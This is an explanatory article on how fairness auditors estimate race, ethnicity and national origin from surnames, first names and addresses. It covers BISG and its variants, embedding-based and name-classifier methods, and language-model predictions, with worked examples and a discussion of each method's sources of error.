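# Inferring race, ethnicity and national origin from names and addresses in fairness audits: thresholded and weighted estimators

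## Why audits have to infer race, and what they try to measure

A US bank that makes car loans must not treat applicants differently because of their race, but it generally may not ask their race either. Its loan files contain names, addresses, incomes, credit scores and decisions, but not race, so auditors have to estimate it. They use surnames and addresses to estimate the probability that each applicant is Black, Hispanic, Asian, white or in another group, then combine those probabilities with the bank's decisions to see whether the groups fared differently. Lending regulators have done this for years and health researchers for longer, and insurance regulators are now considering it for tests of pricing models.

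### Why lenders have no record of race

Both rules go back to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and other protected attributes. Regulation B, which implements the Act and which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers, adds the ban on asking. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with a few exceptions.

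The Federal Reserve Board wrote the ban to prevent discrimination, reasoning that a lender who cannot ask about race or record it is less likely to act on it. *Fair Lending* (2008), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report to Congress, traces the dispute that followed. In 1999 the Board proposed letting lenders collect the data voluntarily. In 2003, after more than 600 public comments, it decided against the change on the grounds that lenders might misuse the data and that records collected without common standards would be unreliable. The people GAO interviewed disagreed about the first reason; several researchers pointed out that small-business lending often happens face to face, so the loan officer already sees the applicant. They mostly accepted the second, and some added that voluntary collection would create a selection problem, because only lenders with good compliance programs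 would volunteer their data.

The Board made one exception, which lets a lender ask about race to test its own compliance, provided it tells applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer. But if the test meets the regulation's conditions, the lender generally does not have to show regulators the results, so the exception does little to help outside auditors.

Mortgages are the large exception. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, a lender who takes an application to buy or refinance the applicant's main home must ask for race and ethnicity, though the applicant may refuse. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) also makes many lenders report the answers publicly. Researchers can therefore run a name-and-address method on real applicants and compare the result with reported race, but this benchmark is imperfect. When someone applies in person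 and declines to answer, the CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003* requires the lender to fill in race "on the basis of visual observation or surname", so part of the benchmark is itself guessed from surnames. Lenders must mark those entries, so researchers can exclude them. Applicants who decline by mail, telephone or internet are recorded as not having provided the information. The data also leave out the smallest lenders, since for 2026 the CFPB exempts banks and other depository institutions with assets of $59 million or less.

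Small-business lenders are due to start collecting demographic data by January 1, 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. No comparable data exist for credit cards and car loans. In 2008, according to GAO, bank examiners' written guidance for dealing with this gap suggested methods such as assuming that an applicant with a Hispanic last name was Hispanic.

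Other fields also lack data on race, for different reasons. Insurers often have no record of their customers' race, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes a draft testing framework in Colorado and a New York circular letter that both contemplate inferring it. In *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*, researchers matched surnames and addresses from Washington State claims to census tables. They estimated race and ethnicity for 819,234 claims, after dropping about 9% of claims for unlisted surnames and about another 9% for unusable addresses. US tax returns do not record race either, so finding out whether the tax agency audits some groups more than others requires estimating it.

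Health records usually have a field for race, but staff often leave it blank or fill it in wrongly. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* found that US Military Health System records lacked race or ethnicity for about 63% of the dependents sampled. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) notes that health plans can ask new members about race but cannot get the same information for existing ones. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked the health records of 5.86 million people to Census Bureau data and found that the two sources disagreed about race or ethnicity for 8.0% of them. Blanks were much more common for Asian and Pacific Islander patients than for others, so an analyst who drops incomplete records loses a larger share of these patients.

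### Disparity, adjusted disparity and discrimination

What an audit tries to measure is a disparity: the average outcome of one group minus the average outcome of another. Let *Y* be 1 if the lender approves an application and 0 if it refuses, and let *A* be the applicant's group. Write μ(*u*) for the average of *Y* among people in group *u*. Then the disparity between groups *a* and *b* is

δ = μ(*a*) − μ(*b*).

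Chen and colleagues use *a* for the advantaged group, so a positive δ means that this group gets the favorable outcome more often.

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for a credit card, and the lender approves 80 of the white applicants and 65 of the Black applicants, a disparity of 15 percentage points. Eighty of the white applicants and 50 of the Black applicants have high credit scores, and the rest have low scores. The lender approves 90% of applicants with high scores and 40% of those with low scores, whatever their race. That rule produces 72 + 8 = 80 white approvals and 45 + 20 = 65 Black approvals. The difference in credit scores therefore accounts for the entire disparity, and there is no disparity among applicants with the same score.

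The 15-point gap is the raw disparity. The zero is an adjusted disparity, the difference between people who are alike in the factors the auditor accepts as legitimate grounds for a decision. Auditors usually compute it with a regression, a statistical model that holds those factors constant.

Neither number settles whether the lender discriminated. An adjusted disparity of zero depends on what the auditor adjusted for. If the score has little to do with repayment, or if past discrimination lowered it, adjusting for it removes the effect the auditor was looking for. (Whether a neutral rule with unequal effects is unlawful is a separate question, and the answer can change. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B in April 2026.) An adjusted disparity above zero may come from a legitimate factor missing from the data. The studies that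 GAO reviewed generally found that lenders refused Black-owned businesses more often, or charged them more, than white-owned businesses with similar risk characteristics. GAO concluded only that discrimination "may play a role". The main data came from a survey of borrowers, which cannot show how any particular lender behaves. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) likewise describes statistics from inferred race as one factor among several in a fair-lending review.

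These difficulties exist even when everyone's race is on file. When it is not, the raw 15 points are a possibly inaccurate estimate.

### Proxy probability and calibration

Some methods give each person a definite label, white or not white. Others give a proxy probability, the estimated probability that a person belongs to a group, given their name, address or both. The simplest comes from a census table. Of the people called Smith, 73% report being non-Hispanic white, so on the surname alone the CFPB gives any Smith a 73% probability of being white. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the dominant method in US practice, starts with the surname probability and updates it using the racial makeup of the place where the person lives.

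Proxy probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the people given a 70% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it. Calibration always depends on the set of people considered. The census figure of 73% white describes Smiths across the country. Among the Smiths who apply to one lender in one city, the white share might be 50% or 90%, and the 73% would then be badly calibrated for that lender's files even if the census table is correct.

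### Why good guesses about people can give a wrong disparity

A proxy's usefulness in an audit depends on whether its mistakes about people's race are related to the outcome. How often it gets a person's race right is at best a very incomplete test.

If a lender approves 80% of 500 applicants in group *a* and 60% of 500 in group *b*, the true disparity is 20 percentage points. A proxy that labels 90% of each group correctly puts 50 people from each into the wrong group, and the disparity the auditor measures depends on which 50 are mislabeled.

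| Who gets the wrong label | Measured approval, *a* | Measured approval, *b* | Measured disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| A random 50 from each group | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
| 50 refused members of *a*, 50 approved members of *b* | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 50 approved members of *a*, 50 refused members of *b* | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The last three rows have the same accuracy, 90%, but the measured disparity ranges from zero to twice the true disparity. The pattern in the third row has a realistic cause. A Black applicant in a prosperous, mostly white neighborhood is more likely than other Black applicants to get a loan, and a method that relies on addresses is also more likely to label that applicant white. Chen and colleagues trace overestimates of disparity to this kind of link between place, income and approval.

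Conversely, a proxy that is nearly useless for identifying any individual's race can still measure the group difference exactly. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two districts. In the first, 60 applicants are Black and 40 white, and the lender approves half of each group. In the second, 40 are Black and 60 white, and it approves 80% of each. An auditor who guesses each applicant's race from their district gets 40% wrong. But because race makes no difference to approval within a district, the auditor can use each district's racial shares and approval rate to calculate the true approval rates, which are 62% for Black applicants and 68% for white applicants.

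Predicting individuals' race and measuring a disparity are separate tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Xin and colleagues think the high accuracy of BISG has misled its users into assuming that any analysis built on it must be sound. In the comparisons they review, disparities measured with inferred race were sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than those measured with reported race. Better calibration would not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues still find errors in the disparity when they assume in their proofs that the proxy probabilities are exactly right for the population under study.

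### Two ways to count one applicant

Consider an applicant whose name and address give a 61% probability of being Black. Auditors have two main ways to use that number.

The thresholded estimator assigns a person to a group if the proxy probability exceeds a cutoff, drops everyone it can't assign, and compares group averages. It counts this applicant as one Black applicant with a cutoff of 50%, but drops the applicant with a cutoff of 80%.

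The weighted estimator counts each person's outcome towards every group in proportion to the proxy probabilities. An applicant with a 0.61 probability of being Black counts as 0.61 of a person in the Black average, and the other 0.39 is divided among the remaining groups.

The weighted estimator gives the right answer in the two-district example. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that it is correct in large samples if race and outcome are unrelated among people with the same proxy information, a condition statisticians call conditional independence. Much of the dispute over these estimates is about whether real lenders' decisions come close to satisfying this condition.

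### From surname lists to BISG

Surnames and addresses were at first used separately to infer race and ethnicity. The Census Bureau has compiled lists of Spanish surnames since 1950. *Asian American Ethnic Identification by Surname* reports that researchers widely used the lists issued with the 1980 and 1990 censuses, but that no list of Asian surnames was as widely accepted. The Federal Reserve used the Spanish list to identify Hispanic borrowers in its reviews of car lending. Geocoding locates an address in a census area and uses the area's racial makeup as a guide to the person's race.

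Surname lists and geocoding complement each other. According to slides by Marc Elliott, a statistician at the research institute RAND, which Brookings (2012) posted, surname lists are best at distinguishing Asian and Hispanic people from others, and geocoding is best at distinguishing Black people. Many Black and white Americans share surnames such as Smith, but because of residential segregation, their addresses help tell them apart.

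The push to combine surname analysis and geocoding came from health research. Health plans wanted to know whether their members received unequal care but often had no record of members' race or ethnicity. Fiscella and Fremont reviewed both tools for this purpose in *Use of Geocoding and Surname Analysis to Estimate Race and Ethnicity* (2006) and found that few published studies had evaluated geocoding. They combined the tools by applying one after the other, which Elliott's slides call sequential triage. In 2008 Elliott and several co-authors replaced the sequence with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, so that surname and address both affect every person's estimate. A year later, *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (Elliott, Morrison and colleagues, 2009) presented the version known as BISG, which added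 the bureau's newest surname list, and checked its results against the self-reported race of 1,921,133 members of a national health plan.

Fair-lending agencies then adopted the method. The CFPB published its procedure in 2014, a year after its first car-lending case, and explained that it used the same public data sources and general method as the health researchers. It left lenders free to build their proxies differently. A health plan that misjudges a gap in care by a few points may put its effort in the wrong place, but a regulator who makes the same mistake may demand millions of dollars from a company. Critics soon asked whether probabilities based on a surname and an address could justify such demands.

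## How a surname and an address become a probability

BISG multiplies figures from two kinds of census table. One gives the percentage of people with each surname who belong to each racial group, and the other counts the residents of each neighborhood by race. The arithmetic for one person takes only a few lines, but it is harder to know whether the tables describe that person.

### The formula

For someone with surname *s* who lives in place *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

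P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = [P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*)] ÷ Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)].

The vertical bar means "given". P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group *r*, which the auditor reads off the surname table. P(*g* | *r*) is the share of group *r*'s national population that lives in place *g*, which the auditor calculates from the group's local and national totals. The Σ adds up the product of these two terms for every group, with *r′* standing for each group in turn. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The US surname tables have six groups: Hispanic people of any race, and non-Hispanic people who are white, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, or multiracial.

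Some researchers write the formula the other way round. Cannon and Rosenman (2026), in *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*, estimated the race of Los Angeles voters by multiplying P(*s* | *r*), the share of a group that bears the surname, by P(*r* | *g*), the group's share of the local population. Both versions give the same answer if they use the same underlying counts. Multiplying P(*r* | *s*) by P(*r* | *g*) gives a wrong answer because each figure already reflects the group's national size, so the product counts it twice.

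### Jackson in two neighborhoods

Jackson is a common surname among both Black and white Americans. A name-history page, *Jackson last name popularity, history, and meaning*, reproduces the 2010 census figures: 708,099 people had the name, of whom 53.04% were Black and 39.89% white. Census tracts are areas that typically have a few thousand residents, and the table below places a Jackson in two invented tracts of 4,000 adults each. The calculation also uses national totals from the CFPB's tabulation of adults in the 2010 census.

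| Group | Share of all Jacksons | Adults in mostly white tract | Probability for a Jackson there | Adults in mostly Black tract | Probability for a Jackson there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.89% | 3,400 | 64.9% | 400 | 1.6% |
| Black | 53.04% | 200 | 29.1% | 3,200 | 97.1% |
| Hispanic | 2.50% | 240 | 1.4% | 280 | 0.3% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.39% | 100 | 0.2% | 60 | under 0.1% |
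| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.06% | 20 | 1.0% | 20 | 0.2% |
| Multiracial | 3.12% | 40 | 3.4% | 40 | 0.7% |

Of the country's 27,464,591 Black adults, 200 live in the mostly white tract, or 7.28 per million. Multiplying by the surname share gives 0.5304 × 7.28 = 3.86. Of the 157,444,597 white adults, 3,400 live in the tract, or 21.59 per million, which gives 0.3989 × 21.59 = 8.61. The products for all six groups add up to 13.27, so the probability that this Jackson is Black is 3.86 ÷ 13.27, or 29.1%.

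The surname alone gave a probability of 53%. Adding the address lowers it to 29% in one tract and raises it to 97% in the other. In a tract with the same racial makeup as the country, it would stay at 53%, because the formula adjusts only for how a tract's racial makeup differs from the country's.

A person named Jackson in a mostly white tract where 5% of adults are Black has a 29% probability of being Black, because a Black American is about seven times as likely as a white American to have that surname. An auditor who mistakenly multiplied the racial shares among people named Jackson by the tract's racial shares would get 7%.

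### When surname and place are related

The formula uses a single value of P(*g* | *r*) for everyone in a group, whatever their surname. This is correct only if surname and place are conditionally independent given race. For example, Black people named Jackson must be spread across the country's neighborhoods in the same way as other Black people. The CFPB says the assumption would be violated if a neighborhood attracted Black people named Jones more than it attracted Black people in general or people named Jones in general.

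Xin and colleagues point out that families violate the assumption, because relatives share surnames and often live near each other. Suppose an extended Black family called Miller owns six houses in a mostly white tract. Miller is a mostly white surname, so BISG makes the same error six times by giving each household a low probability of being Black.

Broad racial categories cause problems on a larger scale. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025) point out that the census category "Asian" covers people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese descent, who have different surnames and live in different parts of the country. An Asian American with the surname Gupta is more likely than Asian Americans overall to live in the eastern United States.

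Many Chinese and Korean Americans are named Lee, as are many white and Black Americans, but few Indian Americans are. In a tract where nearly all the Asian residents are Indian, BISG still uses the national rate at which Asian Americans are named Lee, so it overestimates the probability that a Lee in that tract is Asian. In a tract where the Asian residents are mostly Korean, it underestimates that probability.

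The same thing can happen with Hispanic surnames. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing Census data problems in race imputation*, give the example of Santos. The name may be common among Hispanic people in some areas, and in others among Brazilian Americans, whom the census counts as non-Hispanic white. The national table has one set of percentages for Santos, which may be wrong in both kinds of area.

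Using smaller areas does not solve this problem, because the formula does not include which Asian or Hispanic communities live in each area. An auditor would need name tables for more specific ethnic groups and counts of those groups by area.

### When the tables describe the wrong people

BISG also assumes that the census tables are accurate for the people in the audit. McCartan and colleagues prove that if the tables are accurate, and surname and place are independent given race, the formula gives exactly the right probabilities. They doubt that the tables are ever exactly right, even for the country as a whole. The census undercounts minority groups, the Census Bureau alters its figures to protect privacy, and people are born, die and move after the count.

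In a lending audit, the bigger problem is probably that borrowers are not representative of the country's population. According to the CFPB, Black people made up 12% of US adults in 2010 but 6% of the people who applied for home mortgages and reported their race. The figures were 14% and 7% for Hispanic people, and 67% and 80% for white people. When the bureau added up its BISG probabilities for a later sample of mortgage applications, it estimated that 7.5% of the applicants were Black, while 6.2% had reported being Black.

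This overestimate occurs because P(*r* | *s*) reflects the national group shares. Black people make up 53% of Jacksons partly because the name is common among them and partly because there are many Black Americans. If the Black share of a lender's applicants is half the Black share of the general population, a smaller share of its Jacksons will be Black too.

McCartan and colleagues therefore advise analysts to replace the national group shares with the known or estimated shares in the population they are studying. This takes one extra multiplication. Before dividing by the sum, the auditor multiplies each group's product by

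(the group's share of the audited population) ÷ (the group's share of the national population).

For mortgage applicants in 2010, that ratio is 6 ÷ 12 for Black people and 80 ÷ 67 for white people. If the auditor also adjusts the Hispanic and Asian shares and leaves the two smallest groups alone, the probability that the Jackson in the mostly white tract is Black falls from 29% to about 15%. In the mostly Black tract, it falls only from 97% to 94%. The starting shares matter most for people whose race is uncertain from their name and address.

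A drawback of the adjustment is that the auditor needs to know the applicants' racial makeup. Mortgage data include it, but an auditor of car loans has to estimate it from another source, such as a survey of car buyers. Any error in that estimate affects every applicant's probability.

It also keeps part of the original assumption, that Black applicants have the same mix of surnames and the same spread of addresses as Black adults in general. McCartan and colleagues think this may be more plausible than assuming that the group shares match, but it clearly fails for a lender that operates in only one state. An auditor who sets the group shares to those of a California lender's applicants should also calculate P(*g* | *r*) within California, dividing each tract's count for a group by the group's state total. With national totals in the denominator, the state's racial makeup would count twice.

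### Block, tract or ZIP code

The size of the area limits how much an address can reveal. The CFPB illustrates BISG with a Smith in California, using the whole state to keep the example simple. Knowing the state lowers the probability that this Smith is Black from 22.2% to 16.6% and raises the probability that Smith is Hispanic from 1.6% to 5.4%. These changes are small compared with those for Jackson, because a whole state is much more mixed than most of its neighborhoods.

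The census divides counties into tracts, tracts into block groups, and block groups into blocks, which in a city are often the land between four streets. The procedure the CFPB published in 2014 uses the population of the block group if the mapping software can locate the exact building, or of the tract if the census shows nobody living in that block group. If the software finds only the street or the ZIP code, the CFPB uses the population of the ZIP code. If it finds only the city or state, the CFPB drops the record. Two people named Jackson on the same street can therefore get different probabilities if one address is misspelled.

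The number of records an audit loses this way varies by file. In the CFPB's sample of 216,798 mortgage applications, the software placed all but 66 addresses, while 26,305 surnames were missing from the census table. The Washington State workers' compensation study lost about 9% of its claims because of unusable addresses. If people with unusable addresses differ from the rest, for instance in income, the audit will describe only those who remain.

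Imai and colleagues report that earlier studies got more accurate predictions from census blocks than from larger areas, and Cannon and Rosenman used blocks for Los Angeles. But block counts are small, so a few errors can distort them badly. The Census Bureau introduced some of these errors deliberately, adding random noise to the published 2020 counts so that no one could identify individuals from them. Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house* describes a block north of the White House that contains one house and, according to the published data, had 14 residents. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concluded that the privacy system had impaired the quality of some of the data.

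An error of nine people can completely change the apparent makeup of a block but hardly matters in a tract of 4,000. A tract also combines different neighborhoods, however, so an auditor has to weigh its stability against the loss of detail. The CFPB compromises by using block groups, which are larger than blocks and smaller than tracts.

### Which census tables an auditor can use in 2026

Neighborhood counts and surname tables have usually come out years apart. When the CFPB published its method in 2014, it had to combine neighborhood counts from the 2010 census with surnames from the 2000 census, because the 2010 surname table did not yet exist. The 2000 table covers 151,671 surnames, and the Census Bureau's later *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* covers 162,253.

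The Census Bureau released the 2020 name tables on April 14, 2026. According to *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), they contain 156,621 last names and 53,615 first names that each appeared at least 100 times. An auditor can now take surnames, first names and neighborhood counts from the same census. All these tables leave out rare surnames, which people in some groups are more likely to have than people in others.

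Replacing an old surname table makes little difference for some names. Between 2000 and 2010, the white share of people named Jackson fell from 41.9% to 39.9%, while the Black share stayed at 53.0%. Replacing the table is likely to matter more for Asian Americans. The Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) reports that among the 1,000 most common last names, all but one of the fastest-growing between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian. As the mix of surnames within a group changes, an old value of P(*s* | *r*) becomes less accurate.

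Some differences between the tables come from the bureau's methods rather than from changes in the population. *Last Name Data From the 2020 Census* (2026) explains that the bureau revised its method for the 2010 table and again for 2020. Privacy protection of the 2020 names also produced some negative counts, which the bureau removed from its standard files but kept in a separate set for researchers. Anyone who uses the research files for BISG has to decide how to handle these counts, since the formula cannot turn a negative count into a probability.

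The CFPB also has to adjust the older tables. The Census Bureau withheld the exact count for any group with only two to five bearers of a surname in 2000, so the CFPB divides the missing total evenly among those groups. It also redistributes people whom the neighborhood counts list as "Some Other Race", because the surname table has no such category.

### Adding first names

Ioan Voicu added first names to the method in 2018. Many first names are much more common in one group than in another, so they can help where the surname and address are ambiguous. Xin and colleagues give the formula for the result, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), as

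P(*r* | *s*, *f*, *g*) = [P(*r* | *s*) × P(*f* | *r*) × P(*g* | *r*)] ÷ Σ [P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*f* | *r′*) × P(*g* | *r′*)].

The only new term is P(*f* | *r*), the share of group *r* with first name *f*. Suppose the Jackson in the mostly white tract has a first name that is three times as common among Black people as in every other group. The Black product then rises from 3.86 to 11.59, and the probability that this person is Black rises from 29% to 55%.

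BIFSG also assumes that, among people of the same race, first name is unrelated to both surname and place. The assumption fails when parents choose names from their own language or religion, and the broad census categories again make the problem worse. For example, Maria is probably much more common among Filipino Americans named Santos than among Asian Americans in general. BIFSG uses the name's frequency among all Asian Americans, so it treats the first name of a Filipino American called Maria Santos as stronger evidence against her being Asian than it is.

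Auditors cannot check this assumption with the 2020 census tables, because the Census Bureau published first and last names separately. The tables do provide a national source for P(*f* | *r*). Imai and colleagues had to estimate P(*f* | *r*) from the voter files of six Southern states where voters report their race, and naming habits there may differ from those elsewhere.

Each added input also gives the method another way to fail. If a first name is missing or unlisted, the auditor must either drop the person or use BISG for that record. Xin and colleagues warn that dropping people can change the makeup of the sample, while using BISG for some records means that those people's probabilities rest on less information than others'.

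### Zero counts and the fully Bayesian version

BISG treats the census count for a place as exact, so it rules out any group with a count of zero. If the census found no Hispanic people on a block, P(*g* | Hispanic) is zero, and so is its product with the surname probability. Anyone who then moves to that block gets a 0% probability of being Hispanic, even someone named Gutiérrez.

Imai and colleagues compared 2010 census block counts with voter files from late 2020 and early 2021 in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina. Just under a million voters, or 2.8%, lived on a block where the census had recorded nobody of their race. This was true of about 1% of white voters, 4% of Black voters, 5% of Hispanic voters and 20% of Asian voters, and of 31% of Asian voters in South Carolina. The census counts were ten years old by then, so newer counts should produce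 fewer false zeros, though the noise in the 2020 census data may add some.

The CFPB's procedure switches to the tract only when a block group has no residents. A populated block group with no recorded Hispanic residents still gives a zero, though this should happen less often than with single blocks.

The solution that Imai and colleagues propose is a fully Bayesian version of BISG, which they call fBISG. It treats the racial makeup of a place as unknown and the census count as imperfect evidence about it. In ordinary BISG, written with P(*r* | *g*), a group's local share is *N*(*r*, *g*) ÷ *N*(*g*), where *N*(*r*, *g*) is the census count for the group in that place and *N*(*g*) is the total. fBISG replaces it with

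[*n*(*r*, *g*) + *N*(*r*, *g*) + α(*r*)] ÷ Σ [*n*(*r′*, *g*) + *N*(*r′*, *g*) + α(*r′*)].

Here α(*r*), which Imai and colleagues set to 1, is a small number added to every group's count. The term *n*(*r*, *g*) is the number of other people in the auditor's own file who live in place *g* and whom the model currently assigns to group *r*.

Since nobody's race is known, the program estimates *n*(*r*, *g*) using a procedure called Gibbs sampling. It starts by assigning everyone a provisional race. Then it takes each person in turn, calculates their probabilities from the current counts, and draws a new race for them at random according to those probabilities. It repeats this many times. A person's probability of belonging to a group is the share of rounds, after the results have settled, in which the program assigned them to that group.

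For example, a block has 20 residents, all recorded as white, and nobody else from the file lives there. Imai and colleagues use five groups, so adding one to each makes the Hispanic share 1 ÷ 25, or 4%. If a surname is 200 times as common among Hispanic people as in any other group, a resident with that surname has an 89% probability of being Hispanic, compared with 0% under BISG. Other people on the block with Hispanic surnames would raise the probability further, because the program would usually assign them to the Hispanic group and add them to *n*(*r*, *g*).

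Adding one to each group's count distorts the local shares on very small blocks. On a block with 10 residents, the added ones make up a third of the total, so every group gets a local share of at least 7% unless the file contains other people who live there. In a tract of 4,000 residents, they make almost no difference.

Imai and colleagues also extended the name tables and added middle names, using a term P(*m* | *r*) that works like the one for first names. Together these changes improved predictions most for Asian voters, whom false zeros affect more than any other group except the mixed "other" category. They kept the assumption that surname and place are independent given race. So in the tract where nearly all the Asian residents are Indian, fBISG still overestimates the probability that someone named Lee is Asian, even if the census count is perfect.

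## Predicting national origin, finer ethnic groups and unlisted names

BISG and its extensions work best for names and groups that the census tables include. The US tables leave out rare surnames and do not separate Chinese from Indian Americans or Muslims from Christians. Most other countries publish no such tables. Several newer methods try to fill these gaps by learning from the spelling of names, from who writes to whom, or from the text used to train language models.

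### Surnames missing from the census table

About 10% of Americans have a surname that is not in the 2020 table. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) explains that BISG software typically uses the national racial shares in place of P(*r* | *s*) for these people. The surname then drops out of the BISG formula, so each person's probabilities are the racial shares of the place where they live. For example, someone called Reyes-Vidales in a tract that is 5% Hispanic gets a 5% probability of being Hispanic.

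Some groups are much more likely than others to have unlisted surnames. Dasanaike and Imai found that 12% of two million voters in Florida and North Carolina, where people report their race when they register, had an unlisted surname. Hispanic people made up 31% of the voters with unlisted surnames but only 10% of those with listed ones. For unlisted surnames, BISG relies on the address alone, and its errors for Black and Hispanic voters in this group were largest in the richest tracts.

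To improve predictions for unlisted surnames, Dasanaike and Imai use text embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers. An existing model called E5-Large turns each surname into 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for names that have similar spellings or linguistic roots. They then trained a neural network to predict the racial percentages in the census table from the embedding of each listed surname. For an unlisted surname, the trained network produces six probabilities that add up to 100%. These replace P(*r* | *s*) in the BISG formula, and the rest of the formula stays the same. People with listed surnames keep their usual probabilities.

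Another version embeds the first, middle and last names together. The census has no table of full names, so the researchers trained this version on two million voters from Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina. Unlike BIFSG, it can learn that certain first names and surnames often occur together, as Maria and Santos do among Filipino Americans.

The table below gives the average error, in percentage points, when each method estimates a group's share of the voters with unlisted surnames in a tract.

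| Group and state | Standard BISG | Surname embedding | Full-name embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, North Carolina | 12.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Hispanic, Florida | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Asian, North Carolina | 6.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Asian, Florida | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Black, North Carolina | 10.0 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Black, Florida | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

The surname embedding helps modestly, and most of the improvement comes from the full name. Across all voters the gains are small because most surnames are listed. For example, the error for Hispanic voters in North Carolina falls from 4.5 to 4.0 points. The full-name version's accuracy also depends on where its training data came from. Dasanaike and Imai think it does less well for Hispanic voters in Florida because Hispanic voters make up a larger share of the electorate there than in the four training states.

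All versions were reasonably well calibrated across the whole sample. Calibration was less even among voters with unlisted surnames, and BIFSG had the best calibration for Black voters in this group. Dasanaike and Imai consider this less important, since few researchers study such voters separately. But it would matter in an audit of a lender with many immigrant customers, whose surnames are more often unlisted.

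### What a name reveals about origin, ethnicity, religion and race

Embeddings trained on the census table can predict only the census's six groups. An auditor studying national origin or religion needs different categories, and a name is better evidence for some of these than for others.

A surname usually reflects the language and region of one line of a person's ancestors, so it is most informative about ethnicity, in the sense of descent from a particular people. National origin can mean country of birth, citizenship or family origin, and a name is direct evidence only of family origin. The great-grandchild of Japanese immigrants may have the same surname as someone who arrived from Japan last year. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, adds that marriage between people of different nationalities weakens the link, and that neighboring countries often share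 names. Even people struggle to tell an Argentine from a Uruguayan by name.

A name indicates religion only where religious communities have different naming customs. Survey researchers seeking Jewish respondents have long used lists of surnames that are common among Jews and rare among other people. According to *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024), experts recommend estimating the size of a Jewish population from such a list alone only where earlier estimates exist, and then only as a rough guide. A name cannot show whether someone practices a religion or has left it.

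In *Nationality Classification Using Name Embeddings*, Ye, Han and colleagues (2017) mapped surnames by who emails whom. Hispanic and Asian surnames formed large separate regions, while Black surnames were scattered. The researchers attribute the scattering to the many Black Americans who took white surnames during slavery.

### Classifiers that learn from letters and contacts

Older name classifiers mostly use the letters in a name. EthnicSeer, for instance, was trained on about 215,000 names from Wikipedia to sort people into 12 ethnic groups. A name ending in "-ovich" is probably Slavic, but spelling is less helpful for a name like Lee, which is common in both China and Britain.

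Ye and colleagues built a classifier called NamePrism that also uses people's contacts. People tend to write to others of the same background, so names that often appear in the same contact lists are likely to share an origin. The researchers made embeddings from 57 million email contact lists and combined them with 74 million names labeled by country. NamePrism sorts people into 39 nationality groups, and another version uses the six US census groups. For first name *f*, last name *l* and nationality *N*, it calculates

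P(*N* | *f*, *l*) ∝ P(*f* | *N*) × P(*l* | *N*) × P(*N*),

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. Apart from the missing address, this works like BIFSG and makes the same assumption about first and last names.

The last term, P(*N*), is the nationality's share of the population. Britain and South Africa have similar populations, but the training data had about ten times as many names from Britain, so Ye and colleagues replace this term when they classify people from around the world. An auditor would have to replace it with shares that fit the lender's customers.

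Ming, Shi and Hu (2026) trained NameBERT, a newer classifier that covers 99 countries, on 1.34 million names of academics, using the country of each academic's institution as the label. On held-out names from the same data, it chose the right country 70% of the time. With the countries merged into NamePrism's 39 groups, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 59% for NamePrism.

These labels record where people work, which is a poor match for national origin. A researcher who grew up in China but has published only from an American university is labeled American. NameBERT gives "Y. Wang" a 55% probability of being Chinese because about 57% of the Y. Wangs in the data worked in China. That is close to the correct probability that an academic called Y. Wang works in China, but it would be much too low as the probability that a borrower called Y. Wang has Chinese ancestry.

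### Asking a language model

Large language models need no special training for this task. In Inoshita's test, GPT-4.1-mini predicted the correct nationality out of 99 for 78% of names, compared with 48% for the best of six purpose-built classifiers. Its errors were also less severe, since it often predicted another country in the same region. When the choice was only between six continents, the best language model scored 85% and the best purpose-built classifier 78%.

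The names in that test came from Wikipedia, so the model may have recognized some of the people. Ming and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5 on the names of academics, who are less likely to be famous, and found that it picked the right country out of 99 for 59% of them. Part of the gap may be due to their labels, which are often wrong about origin.

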